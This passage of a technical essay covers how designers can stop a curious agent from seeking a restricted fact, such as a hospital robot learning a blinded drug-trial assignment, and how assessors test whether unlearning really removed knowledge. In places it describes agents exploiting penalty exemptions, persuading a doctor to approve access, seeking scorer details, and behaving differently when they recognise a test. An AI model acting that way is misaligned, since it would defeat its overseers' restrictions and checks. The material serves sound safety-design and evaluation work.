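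The baseline also needs a starting time. Suppose the robot asks the pharmacist at nine o'clock to announce the answer at noon. By noon, the robot would learn R just by waiting, so a baseline that restarts at every step produces no penalty. A baseline that runs from the start of the day does penalize the announcement, but it also gives the robot a reason to silence the pharmacist just before noon. Penalizing the request at nine for its expected effect avoids both problems, if the world model can predict that effect.

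Even then, G − G₀ measures what the robot's action caused, not whether the robot acted in order to learn R. A robot that opens the cupboard to fetch pipettes and sees the list would receive the full penalty. To exempt it, the designers could rerun its decision with the list blanked out and waive the penalty if it still opens the cupboard. The robot could exploit this by storing its pipettes beside the list, which would give it a permitted reason to open the cupboard. Since λ = 1 still cancels the bonus for R itself, the robot would benefit from this only if it had some other use for R.

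## When the agent needs restricted knowledge for something else

A correction that makes curiosity perfectly indifferent to R does not change the extrinsic reward. If knowing which vial holds the drug would help the robot with its task, the extrinsic reward still gives it a reason to open the cupboard.

### What a bet makes a fact worth

Add a bet to the two-bit example. Before the run ends, the agent names a value for R and receives 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. An agent that doesn't know R is right half of the time, so it expects 5. An agent that knows R gets 10. The difference of 5 is the value of information, a concept that the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined in 1966. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, write it as the gap between two maxima:

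value of R = max E[U] with R observed − max E[U] with R unobserved

Here U is the total reward, and each maximum is over all policies the agent could follow. An agent that simply adds up its rewards will give up anything less than 5 to learn R. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this "buying price" from the rise in expected utility. The two can differ for a decision maker who cares about risk, but they are equal for the agent here.

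Suppose the curiosity bonus is one unit per bit and the deduction is λ per restricted bit. Learning R then changes the agent's total by 5 + 1 − λ. Setting λ = 1 makes the curiosity reward indifferent to R, but the agent still gains 5 from the bet, so λ would have to reach 6 to remove the incentive. If the bet paid 1,000, the value of information would be 500 and λ would have to reach 501. No fixed penalty is high enough for every stake, and a penalty set for large stakes distorts the agent's behavior when stakes are small. With λ at 501 and no bet on offer, the agent would give up as much as 500 to avoid learning a single restricted bit.

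Hints are even harder to deter. A hint that is right nine times in ten raises the expected winnings from 5 to 9, so it is worth four fifths as much as R itself. But it gives only 0.531 bits about R, so the deduction is little more than half the deduction for learning R. These figures, like those for the bet, are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment.

| Reliability of the hint | Extra winnings from a bet of 10 | Bits about R | λ needed to deter the agent |
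|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 90 per cent | 4 | 0.531 | 8.5 |
| 60 per cent | 1 | 0.029 | 35.4 |
| 51 per cent | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 348 |

As a hint gets weaker, the extra winnings from it shrink in proportion to its edge over chance, while the information it carries shrinks with the square of that edge. The λ needed to deter the agent therefore grows without limit, so no finite λ deters it from every free hint, even for a bet of 10. With λ at 6, an agent that could choose its hint's reliability would do best with one that is right 80 per cent of the time, for a net gain of 1.61. In practice, collecting hints takes some effort, so the weakest ones aren't worth collecting.

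The bet also makes permitted facts more valuable. Neither P nor the XOR is worth anything on its own to an agent betting on R, but an agent that has read one gains 5 by reading the other. Van Merwijk and colleagues use a similar construction in a proof, where one observation is the key that decrypts the others, so an agent without it can't earn the full reward.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that information is valuable in this way for a wide range of decisions. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and can make a free observation before it chooses an action. The agent then expects to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing at once, and strictly better unless a single action would be best whatever the observation showed.

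Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let g(k,j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that chooses at once must pick the same action for every result, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ g(k,j). An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k,j). Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k,j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k,j)

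because each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term for any single action. In the bet on R, g is 5 for naming the value on the display and 0 for naming the other value. The left side is 5 + 5 = 10, and the right side is 5 + 0 = 5.

Designers should therefore expect the task to give the agent a reason to seek R whenever R could change its best action. With λ at 1, an agent that meets Good's conditions will read R if reading it uses no time or resources and carries no penalty.

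"Free" is a demanding condition, because the observation must not change the available actions or their payoffs. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Reading the list spoils a blind trial in the same way. If the robot's task reward counted only trials that stayed blind, and somebody could tell when one hadn't, that reward would discourage the robot from opening the cupboard.

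### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth questions another of Good's assumptions, that the agent is certain it will update correctly. In one example, Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 or losing $2. Either bet is worth −$0.50 to her, so she should decline. But suppose she thinks that, with probability ε, seeing the first toss will make her commit the gambler's fallacy, so that heads would make her 90 per cent confident that tails comes next. She would then take the bet. Looking at the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she is better off not looking.

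The first toss couldn't have helped Ann in that case, so Neth adds one where it could. The coin has an unknown bias, and if Ann updates correctly after the first toss, she can place a bet worth a third of a dollar. If she is overconfident, she will place a riskier bet worth −$2. She should refuse to look at the first toss if the probability of overconfidence is above 1/7.

Neth proves that for any agent with some chance of updating wrongly, there is a decision in which free information has negative value. The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated to which action is best and that outcomes can have any utility between 0 and 1. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies the argument to AI agents. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard, so real agents will at best approximate it, and a capable agent will probably take into account that it may make mistakes. An agent may also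 refuse free information if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because the information might mislead it.

These exceptions give designers little protection. Suppose the agent has read P and can read the XOR, but thinks it will infer the wrong value of R with probability ε. It expects 10(1 − ε) from the bet if it reads the XOR and 5 if it doesn't, so it will read the XOR unless ε is at least 1/2. Designers wouldn't want to make an agent so unreliable, because the same doubts would also lower the value of permitted information.

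### Reading the value off a diagram

Designers can check whether R could help with a task before they know any numbers. Everitt and colleagues, whose causal diagrams also reveal control incentives, give a test for the value of information. It has three steps:

1. Add an arrow from R to the decision, as if the agent could see R.
2. Treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known.
3. Look for an unblocked path, with arrows in either direction, between R and a reward that the decision can affect.

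A known variable usually blocks any path that runs through it. The rule reverses where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, which then blocks the path unless the agent knows that variable or something it causes. If D is the decision, O the agent's other observations and U the rewards that D can affect, R has no value when

R ⊥ U | O, D

where ⊥ means that O and D block every path between R and U. If some path remains open, there are numbers that would make R valuable. The test applies only if the decision doesn't affect R. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades. The school an applicant attended can help with the prediction, but gender can't, because the diagram doesn't connect it to grades.

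Now take a small research agent, a version of the robot that runs assays in the drug trial. Its task is to report whether a patient's level of some enzyme is high. The diagram contains the chain

R → true level → instrument reading → report

and the reward depends on the report and the true level. The robot sees the instrument reading but not the true level. The path from R through the true level to the reward is therefore open, so R may be valuable.

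Suppose the instrument is right 70 per cent of the time, and the level is high in 80 per cent of patients on the drug and 20 per cent of those on the placebo. For the first patient on vial A, a robot that doesn't know R does best to report what the instrument shows, and is right 70 per cent of the time. A robot that knows R does best to report "high" for the drug and "low" for the placebo, and is right 80 per cent of the time. If a correct report earns a reward of 1, knowing R raises the expected reward by 0.1. It also makes the robot ignore its instrument, which is the kind of bias that blind trials are meant to prevent.

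The designers could instead reward the robot for accurately reporting the instrument reading. The path from R to the reward is then blocked, because it runs through the reading, which the robot has already seen. Knowing R therefore wouldn't help the robot make its report, whatever numbers the problem uses.

This test covers a single decision, but a robot makes many. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a version for several decisions. They delete an arrow into a decision if it can't carry useful information, then test the rest again, because deleting one arrow can make another useless. An observation can have value for a decision only if its arrow survives. The result assumes the agent can choose well at each step without knowing the policy behind its earlier choices. As with control incentives, a surviving arrow doesn't show how large the value is.

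### Information as a means in current agents

An agent may seek R out of curiosity, for its task, or for both reasons. Ward and colleagues' test of intention implies that an agent seeks R to win a bet if it would stop seeking it once it was certain to win anyway.

One reason may not be enough to make an agent act. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Suppose opening the cupboard lowers the robot's reward by 5.3, the bet makes R worth 5, and an imperfect correction leaves a curiosity reward of 0.5. The robot opens the cupboard because the two motives add up to 5.5, and removing either would stop it. A designer who removed only the curiosity could wrongly conclude that the task had played no part.

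*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could seek information to complete a task. In one exercise, agents explored a Linux system after being told they would be asked questions about it. In another, agents had to solve problems within a simulated time limit, which they could meet only by finding a configuration file and editing it to speed themselves up. Across all the tests, only the most capable models of the time showed this kind of reasoning, and no model passed the hardest versions. The researchers also chose prompts that brought out the ability, so the results don't show how often agents would look for information unprompted.

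METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one security incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Tafveez's experiment, described earlier, also fits Good's theorem, since all four models looked at the safety evidence when it was free and created no obligations. The evidence o3 often declined to read wasn't free in Good's sense, because reading it could change what o3 was allowed to do next.

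### Removing the motive or closing the route

The corrective reward described earlier, C = V₀ − (b + V₁), can also account for the task if V₀ and V₁ include the task reward the agent expects from that point on, without R and with R respectively. For a bet of 10, learning R brings a curiosity bonus b of 1 and raises the expected winnings from 5 to 10, so C is 5 − 11 = −6. For a bet of 1,000, C is 500 − 1,001 = −501. The correction changes with the stakes, which a fixed λ can't do. It also changes with the quality of a hint. For the bet of 10, a hint that is right nine times in ten gives a C of −4.53. An agent that learns R anyway still has a reason to bet correctly, because C depends on a forecast, not on how the agent bets afterwards.

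Errors in the correction grow with the stakes as well. If the estimate of V₀ is 1 per cent too high for the larger bet, the agent gains 5 by learning R, as much as it could have gained from the smaller bet with no correction for the task. Task performance also falls, because an agent that doesn't learn R wins half of its bets when it could have won them all.

Designers can also remove R from what the task rewards, for example by rewarding the assay robot for reporting the instrument reading. This works if the agent can observe a suitable substitute for what the designers want, but the robot's reports are then right 70 per cent of the time instead of 80. Some tasks have no such substitute. If the robot must choose the vial that will help a patient, the right choice depends on R. A path-specific objective could score its choices as if its belief about R had not changed, but the robot would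 then have no reason to use R even if the doctors had given it the list.

Withholding observations doesn't remove the agent's motive to get restricted knowledge. If the designers lock the cupboard, R is still worth 5, and the robot will give up as much as 5 to get it another way, such as by asking the pharmacist. Blocking these alternatives can mean withholding useful permitted information. In the grades example from Everitt and colleagues, the program doesn't see an applicant's race, but race influences which school the applicant attended, so the predictions may still respond to race. Withholding the school prevents this, but it also removes evidence about the quality of the applicant's education.

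Sometimes the robot should learn R, for instance when a patient has a severe reaction. Designers could require human approval for specified inquiries, such as any request to read the list. A doctor can then weigh the benefit to the patient against the harm to the trial.

Uncertainty about what people want may give an agent a reason to ask, but that reason can be weak. Neth discusses a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot can act at once or ask a person first. In one version, Rob, an AI assistant, thinks that a hotel booking will be worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice will refuse if she would dislike the hotel. Asking gains Rob only half a unit, and Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. With these numbers, if Rob mistakes yes for no, or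 no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better to book without asking.

Designers should therefore enforce approval, for instance by giving the doctor the only key. But the robot then has a motive to influence the doctor. If a bet of 1,000 depends on R, a persuasive request could gain the robot 500. Approval also takes the doctor's time and covers only the inquiries that somebody thought to list.

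Correcting the total reward as well would remove the robot's motive to influence the doctor, but also its motive to ask, because it would gain nothing from an approved reading. Someone else would have to notice that the patient needed the list unsealed.

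## Testing what the agent still knows and still seeks

An assessor has to test a corrected agent's incentives and knowledge separately, because the agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A robot whose reward is perfectly indifferent to R would still fail a knowledge test if it had glimpsed the list while fetching pipettes. The same test would pass a robot with a faulty correction that had never come across the cupboard, even though the robot might give up reward to open it at the first chance.

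### What the agent will pay

The four situations used earlier to distinguish indifference from aversion can serve as trials, though they don't come from a published protocol. The trials need a matched agent with the same network and training as the corrected one but an ordinary curiosity bonus. R should not be useful for the task.

- **Free.** The assessor records how often the agent reads R's display.
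- **Priced.** The assessor raises the price of reading the display until the agent stops buying.
- **Unavoidable.** The display shows R whatever the agent does. There is no choice to observe, so the assessor compares the reward logs with logs from runs in which the display stays blank.
- **Avoidable.** The display will show R unless the agent pays, as with the sensor that an averse agent disabled. The assessor again looks for the highest price the agent accepts.

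The table gives the expected results for a one-bit R, where λ is the weight on the deduction for restricted bits.

| Trial | Matched agent | Attraction (λ = 0.8) | Indifference (λ = 1) | Aversion (λ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free: how often it reads R | Always | Always | Any rate | Never |
| Priced: most it pays for R | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unavoidable: change in total reward | +1 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.25 |
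| Avoidable: most it pays to prevent R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The matched agent shows whether the trials work. If it doesn't buy R either, perhaps neither agent understands the offer. Fronsdal and Lindner addressed this problem by adding easier versions of their tasks, including some with exact instructions, to distinguish an agent that couldn't do something from one that hadn't thought of it.

The matched agent also provides a baseline for measuring how much of the incentive to learn R remains. If it sacrifices up to 0.4 points of task reward to learn R and the corrected agent sacrifices up to 0.02, then 5 per cent of the original incentive remains. Both agents should give up the same amount to learn P. If the corrected agent gives up less, the correction has also removed some permitted curiosity.

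The assessor should repeat the trials after different histories. An agent with the memoryless reward declines R at the start of the two-bit example, but once it has read P it will give up as much as one bit of reward for the XOR. It's also worth resuming training with the offers available and then testing again, because an agent may decline R only because it never encountered the leak in training.

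Finding an agent's price through yes-or-no offers takes many trials, but a language-model agent can state its price directly if the rules make honesty the best strategy. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to an AI model. Anyone who bid at least the provider's cost got the subscription at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. The bid didn't affect the cost, so people who bid too high risked paying more than the subscription was worth to them, and people who bid too low risked missing one they would have been happy to buy.

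Tests that use prices can mislead without a baseline. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could enter rooms containing letters on four themes. When entry was free, it read an average of 4.6 letters per run on a theme that matched its stated interests, which was 43 per cent of all the letters it read. When entry to that room cost 20 coins, the average rose to 6.0 but the share fell to 36 per cent. It read more letters on every theme in the priced runs, so the rise doesn't show that the charge made this theme more attractive.

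The amount of reward an agent gives up for information also means little if its choices are inconsistent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test for choices made in several environments. The test searches for rewards and information costs under which the agent always made the best use of what it knew and found out the best amount. If none exist, the agent isn't trading reward against information in any stable way. Passing the test doesn't reveal the agent's true reward, because many combinations of rewards and costs usually fit the same choices.

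### Reading R from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts R from the agent's internal states, such as the hidden state of its world model. The assessor records these states over many runs with different values of R, then trains the probe on some runs and tests it on others, without changing the agent.

A probe may be accurate only because it is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word a random tag and trained the same probes to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. They call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

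| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A comparable control for the robot assigns each run a random bit. If the assessor puts states from the same run in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn to identify the run, perhaps from the lighting in the ward, and output its bit. It will then predict the random bits as well as it predicts R.

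Permitted facts can cause false alarms too. If R equals P nine times in ten, a probe that reads only P will predict R with 90 per cent accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem with probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state will rescue a model's answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning rescued the answer more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The paper controlled for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. An assessor can likewise shuffle the values of R among runs with the same P. A probe that reads only P will do as well on the shuffled values as on the real ones.

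*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random labels as a control because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy on the control task is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe memorises, and a low value doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the internal states from every run, but only Alice knows the values of R. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. She then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The length of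 the whole message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. In one layer of ELMo, a probe reached accuracies of 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 on random ones, which look similar. The messages took 96 and 515 kilobits.

An invented example has 1,000 runs, split into blocks that end at runs 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. If the robot's memory stores R plainly, a probe trained on 100 runs might give the right value a probability of 0.99, and the message takes 113 bits. If the memory stores R in a scrambled form that the probe can't decode until it has been trained on 500 runs, the message takes 507 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

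### What a failed probe leaves open

Whether a probe succeeds depends on what it can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this part of the definition. For a family V of predictors, the usable information about R in a set of states X is

I_V(X → R) = H_V(R) − H_V(R|X)

where H_V is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve, without X or with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a narrower family it can be much lower, and it is zero for the logistic regression that couldn't work out R from P and the XOR. Processing can also create usable information, as when somebody decrypts a message, whereas no processing can increase mutual information.

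Limiting the family makes it possible to estimate usable information from samples with a guarantee. If every predictor's log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error after N samples is at most a term for the complexity of the family plus

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

With B = 5 and 95 per cent confidence, this second term is 0.39 bits for 10,000 independent runs and 0.04 bits for a million, so 10,000 runs don't guarantee much for a one-bit secret.

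A failed probe shows only that one family of predictors couldn't extract R from the states the assessor recorded. The agent may store R in another form, in a file, or in weights that didn't affect those states. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, a forgetting method that disturbs a model's activations on restricted text. Probes do badly on models treated with RMU, but people can still extract the restricted knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a safeguard.

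### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

If knowledge is still in the weights, a little training may bring it back, but training on the restricted facts themselves also teaches them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a planted secret returned within one to three training steps, whichever part of the network the researchers had edited to suppress it. Without a comparison model that was never trained on the secret, we can't tell from the number of steps whether training recovered the secret or quickly taught it again. In this case, a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model, which suggests that the training recovered it.

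Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the problem:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on 628 of them.
4. Test it on 157 others.

Learning the 628 facts doesn't help anyone guess the 157 withheld ones, so any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights. In 2024, the researchers tried three forgetting methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy on the withheld questions returned to at least 88 per cent of the original model's.

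As a necessary control, they also took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, where guessing gives 25. The 6.2-point gap is slightly more than the sampling error of 5.5 points, but the researchers had kept the best of several settings, which tends to raise the score.

Newer methods do better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that existing methods mostly change the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that retraining often reverses over 90 per cent of those changes. Their own method targets directions in which activations vary less. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions for Llama 3.1 8B, with 80 per cent of the facts used for retraining.

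| Treatment | Before retraining | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Best earlier method tested | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| The same, restricted to minor directions | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Without the retraining, an assessor would have ranked the two best methods in the wrong order. However, the method's own designers produced this result, and a stronger attack might recover more knowledge.

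In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training it takes to restore a whole field of knowledge, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. They trained models from scratch on text with most medical documents filtered out. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At one billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, the filtered model treated with RMU needed 0.15 million, and the model with interrupted training needed 2.09 million.

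*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found RMU much weaker than strict filtering, at 13 million tokens against 92 million. This is compatible with Glarou and Jaggi's result, because they applied RMU to a model that filtering had already protected.

These counts measure how hard a model is to teach, which isn't the same as how little it knows. The filtered model had never trained on the removed documents, yet it learned medicine 20 times faster than the model with interruptions. Slow relearning is useful in a model that strangers can retrain, but it is weak evidence about whether the robot still holds R.

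Deeb and Roger's test requires some restricted facts for retraining and others for testing, so designers can't use it on a curious agent if the only restricted fact is a single bit. They need many facts, such as the vial assignments from several hundred simulated drug trials. The assessor should also report which parts of the network the retraining could change, because *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that the recovery of a suppressed feature in small networks depends on this.

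A probe can't replace the retraining. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in recent work, the accessibility of knowledge inside a model predicted recovery across models but didn't reliably identify which facts would return.

### Asking indirectly

Some hidden knowledge can be recovered without any retraining. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and erased if none does, though light retraining may still restore some erased knowledge. Different wording can be enough to reveal what a model has retained. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), many treated models seemed to match a model that had never learned the facts, but only on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, their average loss was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never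 learned the facts, so they retained much of the knowledge.

Questions that combine facts are a harder test. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built six kinds, including chains of facts, elimination of alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence, and used them to test six forgetting methods on three models. On Qwen3-14B, one method cut accuracy on direct questions by 80.4 per cent but left accuracy on backward questions slightly higher than before. Direct questions can also understate forgetting. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU cut accuracy by only 22 per cent on direct questions but by 81.3 per cent on elimination questions.

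In the drug trial, an assessor could ask whether nurses should expect patients on vial B to shake. The answer depends on R and the drug's published side effects. A robot that doesn't remember R might still answer correctly by inferring it from the tremor records when asked. The assessor should also put the question to a second robot that has the same permitted facts but has never seen R. If the second robot does as well, the inference closure is incomplete, and the assessor can't tell from the first robot's answer whether it remembers R.

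Agents can also reveal what they know through their actions. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) studies how to make an agent forget an environment it trained in. The researchers tried to reconstruct a 5 by 5 grid from the agent's behaviour, and got half of it right before the forgetting and 20 per cent afterwards. They warn that their reconstruction method was only meant to verify the forgetting, so a better one might recover more. An assessor would also want the score for an agent that had never trained on that grid. The same idea works in the hospital. If somebody can guess R from the robot's routes more often than chance over many simulated trials, the robot's behaviour depends on R.

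A bet gives an agent that knows R a reason to reveal it. After the robot finishes exploring, the assessor closes off every source of R and then rewards the robot for naming it. The assessor must close the sources first because the bet also gives the robot a reason to look for R.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent can give something up to get R in each of 300 trials, and never does. If it made that trade with probability p in each trial, independently, the chance of seeing no trades would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is below 5 per cent when p is above about 0.0099, so the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 1 per cent. For n trials without a trade, the limit is close to 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials.

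The limit applies only to the kind of trial the assessor ran. If the 300 trials cover 20 routes to R with 15 trials each, the limit for any single route is 18 per cent. An average across routes gives little reassurance, because training steers the agent towards whichever route still earns reward.

Trials with one trained agent also give little evidence about the next agent trained in the same way. If one training run in ten produces an agent that has found a leak, an assessor who tests three agents will miss the problem 73 per cent of the time. The assessor would have to test 29 agents to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The limit does not cover an agent that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

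An agent is indifferent to R if the reward it gives up to obtain R, minus the reward it gives up to prevent R, is zero. A small, noisy experiment will nearly always fail to find a difference from zero, so it's better to fix a tolerance beforehand, such as 5 per cent of the reward the matched agent gives up to obtain R, and to accept indifference only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. If single estimates of the difference, as a fraction of the matched agent's figure, have a standard deviation of 0.2, the assessor needs at least 62 independent estimates, even if they average exactly zero.

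### Testing without handing out the secret

The assessor can run the incentive trials without knowing R's value, as long as they know which display is restricted. Knowledge tests are more awkward because probes need labels and questions need an answer key, so testers may end up holding the material the designers wanted to contain.

A custodian can keep the answer key, mark the agent's answers and return only a total over many facts, because a mark on a single yes-or-no question would disclose the answer. Testers can also retrain a model on harmless text to see whether it recovers the restricted knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery after such retraining to similar sentence structure. It uses nonsense questions that copy the form of the real ones, such as which "constellation of harmonics" two musical notes belong to.

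The other option is a stand-in secret, such as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, but a stand-in can make a forgetting method look more effective than it is. The model had learned the birthdays in a late round of extra training, and recovery was below 35 per cent for two of the three forgetting methods. With the same methods, recovery was at least 88 per cent for knowledge from the model's original training. A stand-in should therefore reach the agent at the same stage and by the same route as the real secret.

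It should also have comparable connections to permitted facts. An invented drug trial with its own tremor records and refill orders can test an inference closure, but random birthdays can't because they have no such connections. Permitted neighbours also help testers judge how precisely a method forgets. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports how much forgetting changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to different texts. With RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.05 per cent for hazardous text, 6.04 for permitted text from the same fields and 0.24 for Wikipedia articles. Comparing hazardous text only with Wikipedia would have made the method seem very precise.

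The custodian has to use the real restricted material to test the recogniser that decides what counts as restricted. Stand-ins won't work, because a classifier built to flag weapons-related biology, for example, isn't designed to flag an invented drug trial.

### From symptoms to causes

The likely causes below follow from how each construction works. Several faults can produce the same symptom, so each cause is a place to start looking.

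| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Pays for R from the start | The deduction is too small, or a recogniser misses R's display |
| Declines R at first, but pays for the XOR after reading P | The correction ignores the agent's history |
| Pays for R only when R would reveal P | The reward counts information about P alone |
| Pays for R only when a bet depends on it | The extrinsic reward makes R valuable |
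| Pays to prevent R | The deduction is too large, or time in masked states earns less than time elsewhere |
| Keeps returning to R's display | The bonus rewards surprise at the screen, and the world model can't store R |
| Pays less for P than the matched agent does | The restricted region is too wide, or the correction has shrunk the whole bonus |
| Pays nothing for R, but a probe finds it | The agent learned R in passing, which indifference allows |
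| Probe predicts random labels as well as R | The probe has memorised the runs |
| Probe fails, but answers return after retraining on other facts | The knowledge is hidden, not removed |
| Fails direct questions, but answers combined ones | The forgetting covered only some phrasings, or the agent can infer R from permitted facts |
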